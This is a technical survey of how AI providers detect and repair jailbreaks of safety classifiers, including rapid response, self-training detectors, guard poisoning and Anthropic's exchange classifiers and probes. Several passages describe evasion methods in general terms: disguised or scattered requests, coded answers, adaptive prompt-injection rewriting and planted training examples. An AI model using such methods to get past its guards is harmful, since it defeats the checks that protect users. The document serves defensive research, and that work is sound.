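Rapid response can limit harm only if the provider finds successful attacks early. Suppose attackers succeed $n$ times a day, the provider takes $t_d$ days to discover the attack and the repair takes $t_r$ days. The number of successes before the repair is

$$n\,(t_d + t_r)$$

If discovery takes 30 days and repair takes 5, the total is $35n$. Cutting repair to one day lowers it to $31n$, only 11% less, while cutting discovery to 10 days lowers it to $15n$. The benchmark measures neither period, since the defender starts with a successful attack.

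Peng and colleagues propose bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, and monitoring of past conversations. These work best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists both measures, and Anthropic adopts rapid response itself, aiming to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks.

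The third condition is that each failure does little harm. If a single answer can cause a disaster, a repair the next day comes too late. Rapid response suits misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, because the provider can interrupt it partway. It also helps if people test a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the chatbot swear, before they try anything dangerous. Peng and colleagues say that AI companies have little control over these factors and that more research is needed on how misuse happens in practice.

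In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the discovery of attacks. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator with a customer-service chatbot. In a first test, Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. When the team disguised the same prompts in three ways, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%, depending on the disguise.

AdaptiveGuard is a guard with only 137 million parameters that also measures how unfamiliar each prompt is. It converts the prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ and calculates the distance to the nearer of two averages $\mu_c$, one for safe and one for unsafe training prompts:

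$$d(x) = \min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training prompts spread around their averages, so a deviation counts less in directions where familiar prompts vary a lot. If $d(x)$ exceeds a set limit, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and updates the guard. In tests, this method found 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alerts were correct. The guard needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, and kept a median F1 of 85% on familiar prompts.

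Alerts would be less reliable in live traffic, where attacks are rare. If half the test prompts were attacks, the published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the familiar prompts. With one attack in 10,000 messages, the detector would raise more than 300 false alerts for each correct one. A guard model that updated automatically after every alert would then train mostly on harmless messages.

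An attack can also get past a guard without taking an unfamiliar form. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested AdaptiveGuard on two kinds of misinformation written as plain text, and its detector flagged none of the examples. For four other new threats, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues were comparing AdaptiveGuard with their own system, so they had an interest in the result. Still, it is plausible that the detector would miss plain-text misinformation, because a false claim about a territory can look like any other sentence on the subject.

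### The same loop in production

A system called SESG has been updating the guard model of the Chinese security company Sangfor since April 2026. It follows the steps from *Rapid Response* but adds more checks and starts from at least 30 confirmed examples of a threat instead of one.

Sangfor's security staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums. To find new kinds of harmful content, the system also measures the average distance in meaning between each message and its ten nearest training texts. It keeps messages whose average distance exceeds that of 99% of the training texts, then groups them. Because about 1% of familiar messages would also exceed this limit, staff review only groups of 30 or more, so an attacker who sends five messages will not form a group large enough for review. Ming and colleagues say customers report most of the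 new kinds of harmful content that the guard misses. For example, a bank noticed that the guard had passed requests for help with gambling.

Once a person confirms a new jailbreak, a language model turns the examples into rewriting rules. The system then applies the rules to labeled requests from Sangfor's own collection, which cover ten categories of harm. It also rewrites harmless requests in the same style, so the guard learns that the style alone is not a violation. This addresses the weakness in the earlier experiments, where the harmless training prompts were ordinary chat messages and only the attacks had an unusual form.

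For a new category of harm, the harmless examples are all on the same subject as the harmful ones. The gambling examples, for instance, include a harmless question about how to quit and a harmful request for help placing bets. Each round produces about 4,000 texts, and a second program checks every label against instructions written for that threat.

The system then runs each text through the deployed guard eight times. It keeps every text that the guard misclassifies at least once or classifies with low confidence, plus a sample of the easy ones. Leaving out the easy texts lowered F1. In the gambling round, F1 was 90.1 with difficult texts only, 97.3 with all 4,000 texts and 98.6 with the chosen mixture of 2,740. In a round about role-play jailbreaks, the scores were 89.4, 98.5 and 98.4. The selection therefore reduced the amount of training data without clearly improving on the full set.

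The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for six threats over six rounds of retraining, with the threats listed in the order the team dealt with them. The test sets were drawn mainly from customers' traffic.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
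| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each round of retraining improved the guard against the attack it targeted, and later rounds did not undo the improvement. Retraining helped much less against attacks that had not yet been targeted. After five rounds, the guard's score on requests written in mathematical symbols had risen by about 11 points, and the sixth round, which targeted them, added another 28. A guard retrained this way still depends on someone noticing each new kind of attack.

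The protection extended to examples of the same kind of attack from other sources. Ming and colleagues recreated published attacks that use classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical logic. The final guard scored 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 on them, although none had been in its training data. As in *Rapid Response*, these attacks predated the repaired guard and were not adapted to it.

The role-play row shows a different problem, which is false alarms. The original guard caught 97% of the harmful requests but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones, and its F1 was still fairly high at 84.1. After the repair, it blocked 1.7% of the harmless requests and caught slightly more of the harmful ones. A guard can err mainly through false alarms when it meets an unfamiliar style, and a team that logged only misses would not have found this fault.

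A round took about 16 hours, including 2 hours of human work, or 24 hours when the guard needed an extra stage of reinforcement learning. Sangfor's staff had previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat. These times are counted from when someone begins to confirm the threat, so they exclude the days or weeks an attack may go unnoticed.

Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and staff took over. The quality of the model writing the examples clearly mattered there, regardless of what the *Rapid Response* experiments found for attacks in better-covered languages. SESG also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it would not address jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation.

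### Planted examples

A system that trains on observed attacks gets some of its training data from attackers, who could use it to poison the system. Generating variants of each attack increases this risk, since one submitted text can become many training examples. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning about 1% of the training data can make a guard retrained this way err badly, either blocking harmless prompts or passing harmful ones.

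The first of the two countermeasures tested was a language model that inspected each observed attack before the variant writer received it. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine attacks and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones. Discarding a flagged attack matters little if the provider has hundreds of others, but it can prevent the repair if the provider has only one. Removing just the planted material did not work well. In 35% of the correctly flagged cases nothing was left, and in 56% traces of the planted material remained.

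The second countermeasure was a variant writer trained to ignore instructions hidden in the texts it processes. In the case Huang and colleagues tested, this reduced the share of harmless prompts on one subject that the guard wrongly flagged from 98% to 0%. They caution that their attacks were fixed in advance, and that other researchers have broken similar defences by adapting their attacks. They also think a model specialised in paraphrasing might be harder to manipulate, but would probably write worse variants than the best general models.

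They conclude from these results that a rapid-response system cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulated data all at once. Their experiments show the tension but do not prove it is unavoidable. By hardening the writer, a team can remove at least one weakness and still generate variants.

At Sangfor, a person must confirm each threat before a round begins. This causes a delay, but Ming and colleagues say they keep the step partly to make the system hard to poison. The rewriting rules may help too, because the requests in the training data come mostly from Sangfor's own collection rather than the attacker's text. Ming and colleagues report no test with planted examples, so nobody knows how much either measure protects the system.

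Every round retrains the original base model on all the data kept so far. If a new version turns out badly, the team can return to the previous one. If planted examples caused the problem, the team must also delete them from the stored data, or the next round will train on them again. Before release, the new guard must reach an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. This rule catches a general decline but can miss a weakness that appears only with inputs the team did not think to test.

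Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied poisoning by a company insider who can edit the training data directly. They found that a small and nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to damage the classifier, however large the training set, and that ordinary robustness tests might not reveal the damage.

If the number of planted examples stays constant, spot checks become less useful as the training set grows. Suppose an attacker plants 50 examples and a reviewer reads 200 chosen at random. In a training set of 10,000, the reviewer would find one planted example on average. In a set of 100,000, the average falls to 0.1, so most reviewers would find none. Bowers and colleagues recommend restricting who can reach the training data. They also mention automated review of every example and review of each change through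 version control, which records who altered what, but they did not test either.

Such records would also help against outside attackers. If a provider stores the source of every training example, including the observed attack behind each variant, it can trace a suspicious group of variants back to one submission and delete the whole group before the next round of retraining.

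## Weekly retraining over ten months of jailbreaks

*Rapid Response* starts from an attack someone has already found, and Sangfor's system needs a person to confirm each new threat. A cheaper approach is to let a detector label its own traffic and learn from those labels. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tried this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, using ten months of dated prompts. Their detector did as well when trained on its own labels as on human ones, but only under conditions that a real service may not meet.

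### A dated collection of jailbreaks

Most collections of jailbreaks have no dates, so researchers cannot use them to study how a detector's performance changes over time. Chatbot companies have dated traffic but keep it private. Piet and colleagues therefore collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

The benign prompts came from WildChat, a public collection also used in the *Rapid Response* experiments. The team checked them for jailbreaks by having a chatbot answer every prompt. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1,200 of the answers, and the team read the corresponding prompts and found 54 jailbreaks.

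About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The team simulated another 3,000 using JailbreakChat, a public website where people posted and voted on jailbreak templates, which are texts with a gap for any harmful request. Archived copies of the site record the votes, but nobody knows how often people used each template. The team drew ten templates a day, choosing at random between two rules each time. One rule favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the other favoured those whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. The team filled each gap with a different harmful request.

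The site supplied only 76 templates, so each appears about 40 times on average. A detector that has learned a template is then tested repeatedly on the same template with new requests inserted. This is realistic, because people do copy popular jailbreaks, but it makes the test easier than one with 3,000 separately written attacks.

### How an unchanged detector aged

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the first month of data, using human labels, and then left it unchanged. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

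The decline looked gradual. The team also recorded the detector's lowest confidence on any jailbreak each day, and this fell slowly too. That gave them reason to think a detector could keep up by learning from its own verdicts. However, they averaged these figures over 28 days, which would hide a sharp drop that lasted only a week.

### Training on the detector's own labels

The method is called self-training, and it works as follows:

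1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt from the following week as a jailbreak or benign.
3. The team treats those labels as correct and adds the prompts to the training data.
4. The team trains a new detector on all the data so far, and that detector labels the next week.

The table compares a self-trained detector with an unchanged one and with one that the team retrained every week on human labels. It gives the share of jailbreaks each missed at two false-alarm rates.

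| Detector | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

At the stricter setting, self-training cut misses from about one in 24 to one in 330. Over ten repeats of these experiments, the results for both retrained detectors hardly varied, while the unchanged detector's miss rate had a margin of error of two percentage points. The improvement is clear, but its exact size is uncertain. In the last month of data, the self-trained detector still missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at either false-alarm rate, and retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

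It may seem odd that a detector can improve by learning from its own verdicts. A simplified case shows how it can. Suppose the detector catches a share $q$ of the prompts that use a new variant, and the retrained model cannot tell the caught prompts from the missed ones. If the retrained model gives them all the same probability $p$ of being jailbreaks, its average loss on them is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

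This is smallest when $p=q$. If the old detector caught 90% of the variant, the new one gives every such prompt a probability of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches them all, including the 10% that the old detector missed. Weekly retraining can repeat this improvement each time the attacks change slightly.

### Less data, fewer updates and cheaper models

Self-training was much less reliable when the team started with only one week of human labels. The self-trained detector could not reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so the next table uses rates of 1% and 0.3%.

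| Retraining after one labelled week | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Own labels, weekly | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Own labels, monthly | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Own labels, every two months | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Human labels, weekly | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Human labels, every two months | 0.3% | 0.4% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, every detector in the table that was retrained on its own labels did worse than the one never retrained. At 0.3%, weekly self-training helped, but the benefit almost vanished at longer intervals. Retraining on human labels worked well at any interval, so the problem was the detector's own labels rather than less frequent retraining.

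The team also tried to save computation by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. For this test, it again used a full month of initial labels and retrained weekly. At a 1% false alarm rate, the unchanged detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks. Retraining reduced this to 0.2% with all the data, but the miss rate was 2.2% with the least certain half and 3.2% with the least certain tenth. In self-training, the prompts a detector finds difficult are also the ones it is most likely to label wrongly. Sangfor's system also favours difficult examples, but it checks their labels first.

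Finally, the team tried two detectors that need less compute. One was TinyLlama, which is about a third the size of the original 3-billion-parameter model. For the other, the team left the original model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. The table shows their misses at a 1% false-alarm rate, after a month of initial labels.

| Detector | Never retrained | Human labels, weekly | Own labels, weekly |
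|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fully fine-tuned | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| TinyLlama | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Small classifier on an unchanged model | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

All three configurations worked well when trained on human labels, but only the original did when trained on its own labels. The team ran each of these economy tests once, so small differences may be noise, but the gap between 0.3% and 5.4% is too large to dismiss. Self-training matched human labels in one favourable configuration, so a team with a smaller model or less labelled data should not expect the same result.

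### Rare attacks and moving thresholds

Jailbreaks make up about one in six prompts in the collection, a far larger share than most services would see. The share matters because self-training turns false alarms into training labels. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would label about 20 of the 19,650 benign prompts "jailbreak", compared with nearly 3,900 real jailbreaks. In the hypothetical service with 10 million messages a day, false alarms at that rate outnumber correct flags by about ten to one, so most "violating" labels would be wrong. Piet and colleagues did not test self-training with attacks that rare.

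An operator also has to choose a threshold for each new detector, because the old threshold may not suit the new detector's scores. Researchers need to know which prompts are benign to report misses at exactly 0.1% false alarms, and a service that relies entirely on its detector's own labels does not have that information.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They kept each probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the underlying language model with an updated version. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of benign prompts. In 10 of 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it at least halved. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. A team that checked only the ranking would have missed this, because the probes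 still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost exactly as well as before.

In the nine tests of the study's first phase, using stored benign prompts to reset the threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to its target without new labels. A team that uses self-training could do the same with recent benign prompts after each weekly update.

### When the attacks change suddenly

Self-training relies on the old detector catching most examples of each new variant. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on jailbreaks from two automatic attack programs, AutoDAN and GCG, which had produced none of the prompts in the collection. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a chatbot, it caught 10% of AutoDAN's and 14% of GCG's. It caught 99.8% of the human-written jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

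By the earlier calculation, if $q=0.14$, the new detector learns to give every prompt of that kind a probability of 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, it lets all of them through, including those the previous detector caught. The wrong labels stay in the training data, and each further week of the attack adds more.

This is a prediction, because Piet and colleagues did not add the AutoDAN and GCG prompts to the weekly retraining. Real attacks also vary more than the calculation assumes, and a model might learn enough from the correctly labelled 14% to recognise some of the others. A few human labels could also change the result.

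Evidence from live services suggests that a guard's labels can be badly wrong on a new threat. When Ming and colleagues tested Sangfor's original guard on requests for help with gambling, it flagged only 43% of the harmful ones, along with 18% of the harmless ones. Self-training on those labels would have taught the guard that most such requests were acceptable. The guard also blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play prompts, and self-training would have taught it to keep blocking them.

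Guards can also do badly on new prompts without any obvious change in attack method. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten guard models. The most accurate one classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the new prompts that did not come from public datasets. The prompts are grouped by origin, not date, so the comparison does not measure drift. It suggests that a guard can look reliable on familiar prompts and still be a poor source of labels for unfamiliar ones.

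Malware researchers met this problem earlier and call it self-poisoning. *ADAPT* (2025) describes how a model's labels become less reliable as its inputs change, and how training on those labels then reinforces the errors. Unlike the deliberate poisoning discussed in the previous section, this can happen without an attacker planting anything. *MORPH* (2024) recommends self-training for gradual change but warns that even very confident predictions can be wrong. It combines self-training with active learning, in which people label a small selection of examples.

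Moderation teams could try the same compromise. Piet and colleagues compared labeling every new prompt by hand with labeling none, so their results do not show how much it would help to label a few hundred prompts a week.

### Judging a jailbreak by its effect

Piet and colleagues built a second system, which they call active monitoring, to find attacks that the detector misses. It tests whether a prompt reliably makes a chatbot give harmful answers, regardless of what the prompt looks like.

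The system keeps only prompts whose answers OpenAI's moderation service flags. A language model then separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the suspected jailbreak text, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small chatbot. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

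Counting types of harm helps to separate a reusable jailbreak from other prompts that produce bad answers. A long story written to obtain one kind of content tends to produce that content whatever request the system inserts, so all ten answers show the same type of harm. If the original text did not make the chatbot more likely to comply, the chatbot should refuse most of the new requests.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The self-trained detector missed only 0.2% of all attempts at the same false-alarm rate. But active monitoring needs no training on known attacks, its performance stayed constant over the ten months, and it did much better on unfamiliar attacks. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer, it caught 51% of those from AutoDAN and 79% of those from GCG, about five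 times as many as the detector. Most of its remaining misses came from the separation step, which often failed when part of the prompt was nonsense.

Active monitoring works only after the chatbot has answered, so it cannot prevent the first harmful answers. It also depends on the chatbot used for testing. Some false alarms arose because that chatbot answered harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Others came from the moderation service, which in one case wrongly flagged the answer to a request to shorten the profile of a "professional beach bum".

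Piet and colleagues think these false alarms make active monitoring unsuitable for automatic retraining, since each one would become a wrong training label. They suggest using it to alert analysts, who could confirm a new attack and add examples to the detector's training data. Active monitoring could catch three quarters of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and that the detector missed.

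Analysts would still need a way to sort the alerts, because a 1% false-alarm rate in the hypothetical service means about 100,000 false alerts a day. Piet and colleagues also tried combining the systems without human review, by having active monitoring reclassify whatever the detector had let through. Misses fell from 0.2% to 0.1%, while false alarms rose from 1% to 1.1%. If all 1,000 daily violations in the hypothetical service were jailbreaks, that would mean one more catch and about 10,000 more false alarms a day.

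### Noticing that something has changed

Monitoring the classifier's scores might give a warning with less effort. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the distribution of recent scores with an earlier one and raised an alarm when they differed too much. With a window of 100 scores, the method detected 86.8% of the test changes, after about 40 steps on average. However, most of these tests replaced benign prompts with harmful ones, and Leong cautions that they measure a change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy. An evasion that scores like an ordinary message might not change the distribution enough to raise an alarm.

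Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, looked for new attack methods in a stream of jailbreaks. Their system reads the chatbot's internal activations for each prompt $x$. For every known method $k$, it calculates $p_k(x)$, roughly the share of stored prompts from that method that are at least as unusual for it as $x$ is. It then averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and takes the smallest average:

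$$C_t=\min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t}-\log p_k(x_r)$$

For prompts from a known method, the average for that method should be about 1, so $C_t$ stays low. If every $p_k$ is around 0.02, the recent prompts don't fit any known method, and $C_t$ is about 3.9. The system raises an alarm when $C_t$ stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

In streams that switched to an unseen method halfway through, this system detected the change 45.8% of the time. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected it 64.8% of the time. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that contained a single known method. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped 30.4% of successful attacks. When the researchers also sent suspicious streams for stricter review, that share rose to 37.4% with the first version and 40.0% with the second. These two higher figures assume that the review would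 stop every attack it received.

New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to notice. Self-training may have the best chance of working on these, since the old detector is more likely to label them correctly. The two approaches could complement each other, although nobody has tested them together. Using them in a live service would also be harder, because the attacks a guard misses are mixed in with millions of harmless messages, whereas these streams contained only jailbreaks.

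AdaptiveGuard, the Transurban project's guard, avoids that obstacle by checking whether each incoming prompt is unfamiliar. But when Yang and colleagues tested how well it learned from new jailbreaks, they used 992 prompts that it had already recognised as unfamiliar. The good results therefore apply to attacks that the system notices, and the test didn't measure what happens with the rest.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

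Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not adapt to it. They study only human-written, single-message jailbreaks that work with many different requests. Within those limits, the slow drift they measured is plausible, because a good template spreads from user to user and stays in use for months.

An attacker who can test prompts against the current detector has no reason to change them slowly. He can keep rewriting a prompt until it passes, and every prompt that passes enters the next week's training data labelled as benign. Weekly retraining might then make the detector worse at catching the attacks in use.

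Later benchmarks often rely on the same assumption. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. Its attacks come from a fixed set, and the attacker gets no feedback.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much feedback can strengthen attacks. The team collected 32,187 prompt injections found on real web pages between September 2025 and September 2026. Some attacks succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks when the team replayed them unchanged against AI agents that browse the web. After a program rewrote them in response to each agent's behaviour, they succeeded on up to 95% of tasks, with an average of 79% across agents. The attacks targeted the agents rather than a detector, so the figures do not carry over directly to self-training.

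Each injection in the collection has a date, so researchers could use it to repeat the drift experiment on recent, real attacks. The results would still understate how much detectors miss. Chen and colleagues found their candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of 25 text patterns, so the collection excludes any injection that escaped both.

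## Anthropic's deployed classifiers: repairs by data and repairs by design

Weekly retraining and rapid response both repair a guard by changing its training data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, has done this too. But it also faced attacks that more examples could not stop without unacceptable drawbacks, because each of its guards checked only half of the conversation. Its papers and announcements cover one family of guard models from January 2025 to September 2026. In June 2026, one reported bypass took the company's newest model off the market for almost three weeks.

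### Training data from a list of rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten is not much use to an amateur who wants to make a weapon, because he needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

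The team started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers. Programs translated these texts, paraphrased them or turned them into known kinds of jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. Another model read descriptions of known jailbreak methods and wrote new attacks. If the policy changes, the team can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for examples of real misuse.

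From this data the team trained two guards. The input check reads the user's prompt. The output check reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, and after every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the answer has tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and the label $y$ applies to the whole of it, the main part of the training loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L\big(y,\;p(\text{harmful}\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\big)$$

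Training therefore penalises the guard for a wrong estimate at every token, which teaches it to recognise a harmful answer early. As training went on, the team gradually replaced each estimate with the highest one so far in the answer, because a service cannot reverse a decision to stop an answer.

The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could mistake a coded answer for a harmless one. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to set up a code.

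### The first red-teaming programme

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it got answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

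The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The scoring method also played a large part in the best reports' success. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned points by including a lot of material. In a sample of the participants' prompts, only about 16% drew a harmful answer from a model with no safety training. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, adding an input check reduced it to 2%, and adding both checks reduced it to 0.5%.

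The team found that one report of apparently complete success came from a programming fault, a kind of failure that retraining can't repair. The service had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output check flagged the answer.

To make the system usable, the team greatly expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds, added more kinds of augmentation and switched to a smaller model. It then ran automated attacks that asked about chemical weapons, using methods absent from the training augmentation. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them, though nobody adapted the attacks to the new version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bounty programme had produced one universal jailbreak against this generation.

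The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The increase in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry.

### Why more examples could not close the gap

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless material, so the input check missed it. Others got the chatbot to disguise its answer, sometimes in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt.

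A little logic shows why training data alone is a poor remedy for the second weakness. Two separate checks allow a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$ when

$$s_{\text{in}}(x)<\tau_{\text{in}}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{out}}(y)<\tau_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose one user invents a private vocabulary for a game and gets a harmless story, while another asks for cooking advice and gets a recipe. If the two checks pass both conversations, as they should, they must also pass the first user's prompt followed by the second user's answer, because each half passes on its own. That combination is a violation if the private vocabulary gives the recipe's words a dangerous meaning. However many examples the team adds, the two checks can catch it only by also blocking one of the harmless conversations.

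The first generation of classifiers blocked prompts that set up codes, even though this also stopped people who enjoy puzzles and word games. Blocking these prompts fails when an attacker hides the instructions well enough. Dinan and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem in 2019, when their detector identified offensive replies more accurately if it was also given the preceding conversation.

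Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two checks with an exchange classifier, a single classifier that processes the prompt and then the answer, with the prompt still in context. They extended their ordinary input check to the answer without special training, so the repair changed what text the classifier processes.

Disguise also makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, it got 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

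### Cutting the cost with a cascade and probes

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the separate checks, partly because a larger model now read the answers. Any gain in robustness may therefore be due in part to the model's size.

To save computation, the team put a cheaper classifier in front of it, much as large platforms do with posts. Only exchanges that this first stage finds suspicious go on to the second. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange and the first passes on a share $f$, the average cost is

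$$c_1+f\,c_2$$

The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost was therefore $0.33c_2+0.10c_2=0.43c_2$, where $c_2$ is the cost of running the second stage. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that, so most of the remaining savings had to come from making it cheaper. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first stage can flag traffic more readily.

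The researchers did this with a probe on the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. For the activations $h_t$ at token $t$, a basic probe calculates

$$p_t=\sigma(w^\top h_t+b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and training sets the weights $w$ and $b$. The chatbot has to compute $h_t$ anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. In an example with open models, Cunningham and colleagues put a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

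Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is harder, because each label covers the whole exchange and a harmful answer may open harmlessly. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score those openings as harmful. The team therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one outlier could not trigger a block.

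On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The decision on that traffic is based on a weighted average of the two scores.

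Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations harder to manipulate than its answers. But a probe is tied to the model it reads, so a new chatbot needs a new probe. If the operator keeps the old one, false alarms can jump, as Shire and Kim found after model updates.

### How much stronger the new designs are

The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

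| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

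The evidence that robustness improved comes from very few failures. The exchange classifier had two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the separate checks' rate. The final system had one in 1,736 hours of red-teaming, compared with between three and four expected at the separate checks' rate and about two at the two-stage cascade's rate. Chance could explain any of these differences. Combined, the three systems that read whole exchanges had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, while the separate checks had 13 in 695,000, which is better evidence that the new design helped. However, the chatbots and some of the questions and payments also changed between programmes, which could have affected the results.

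The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. In the table, the older design's rate is 0.073%, so the drop is only about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

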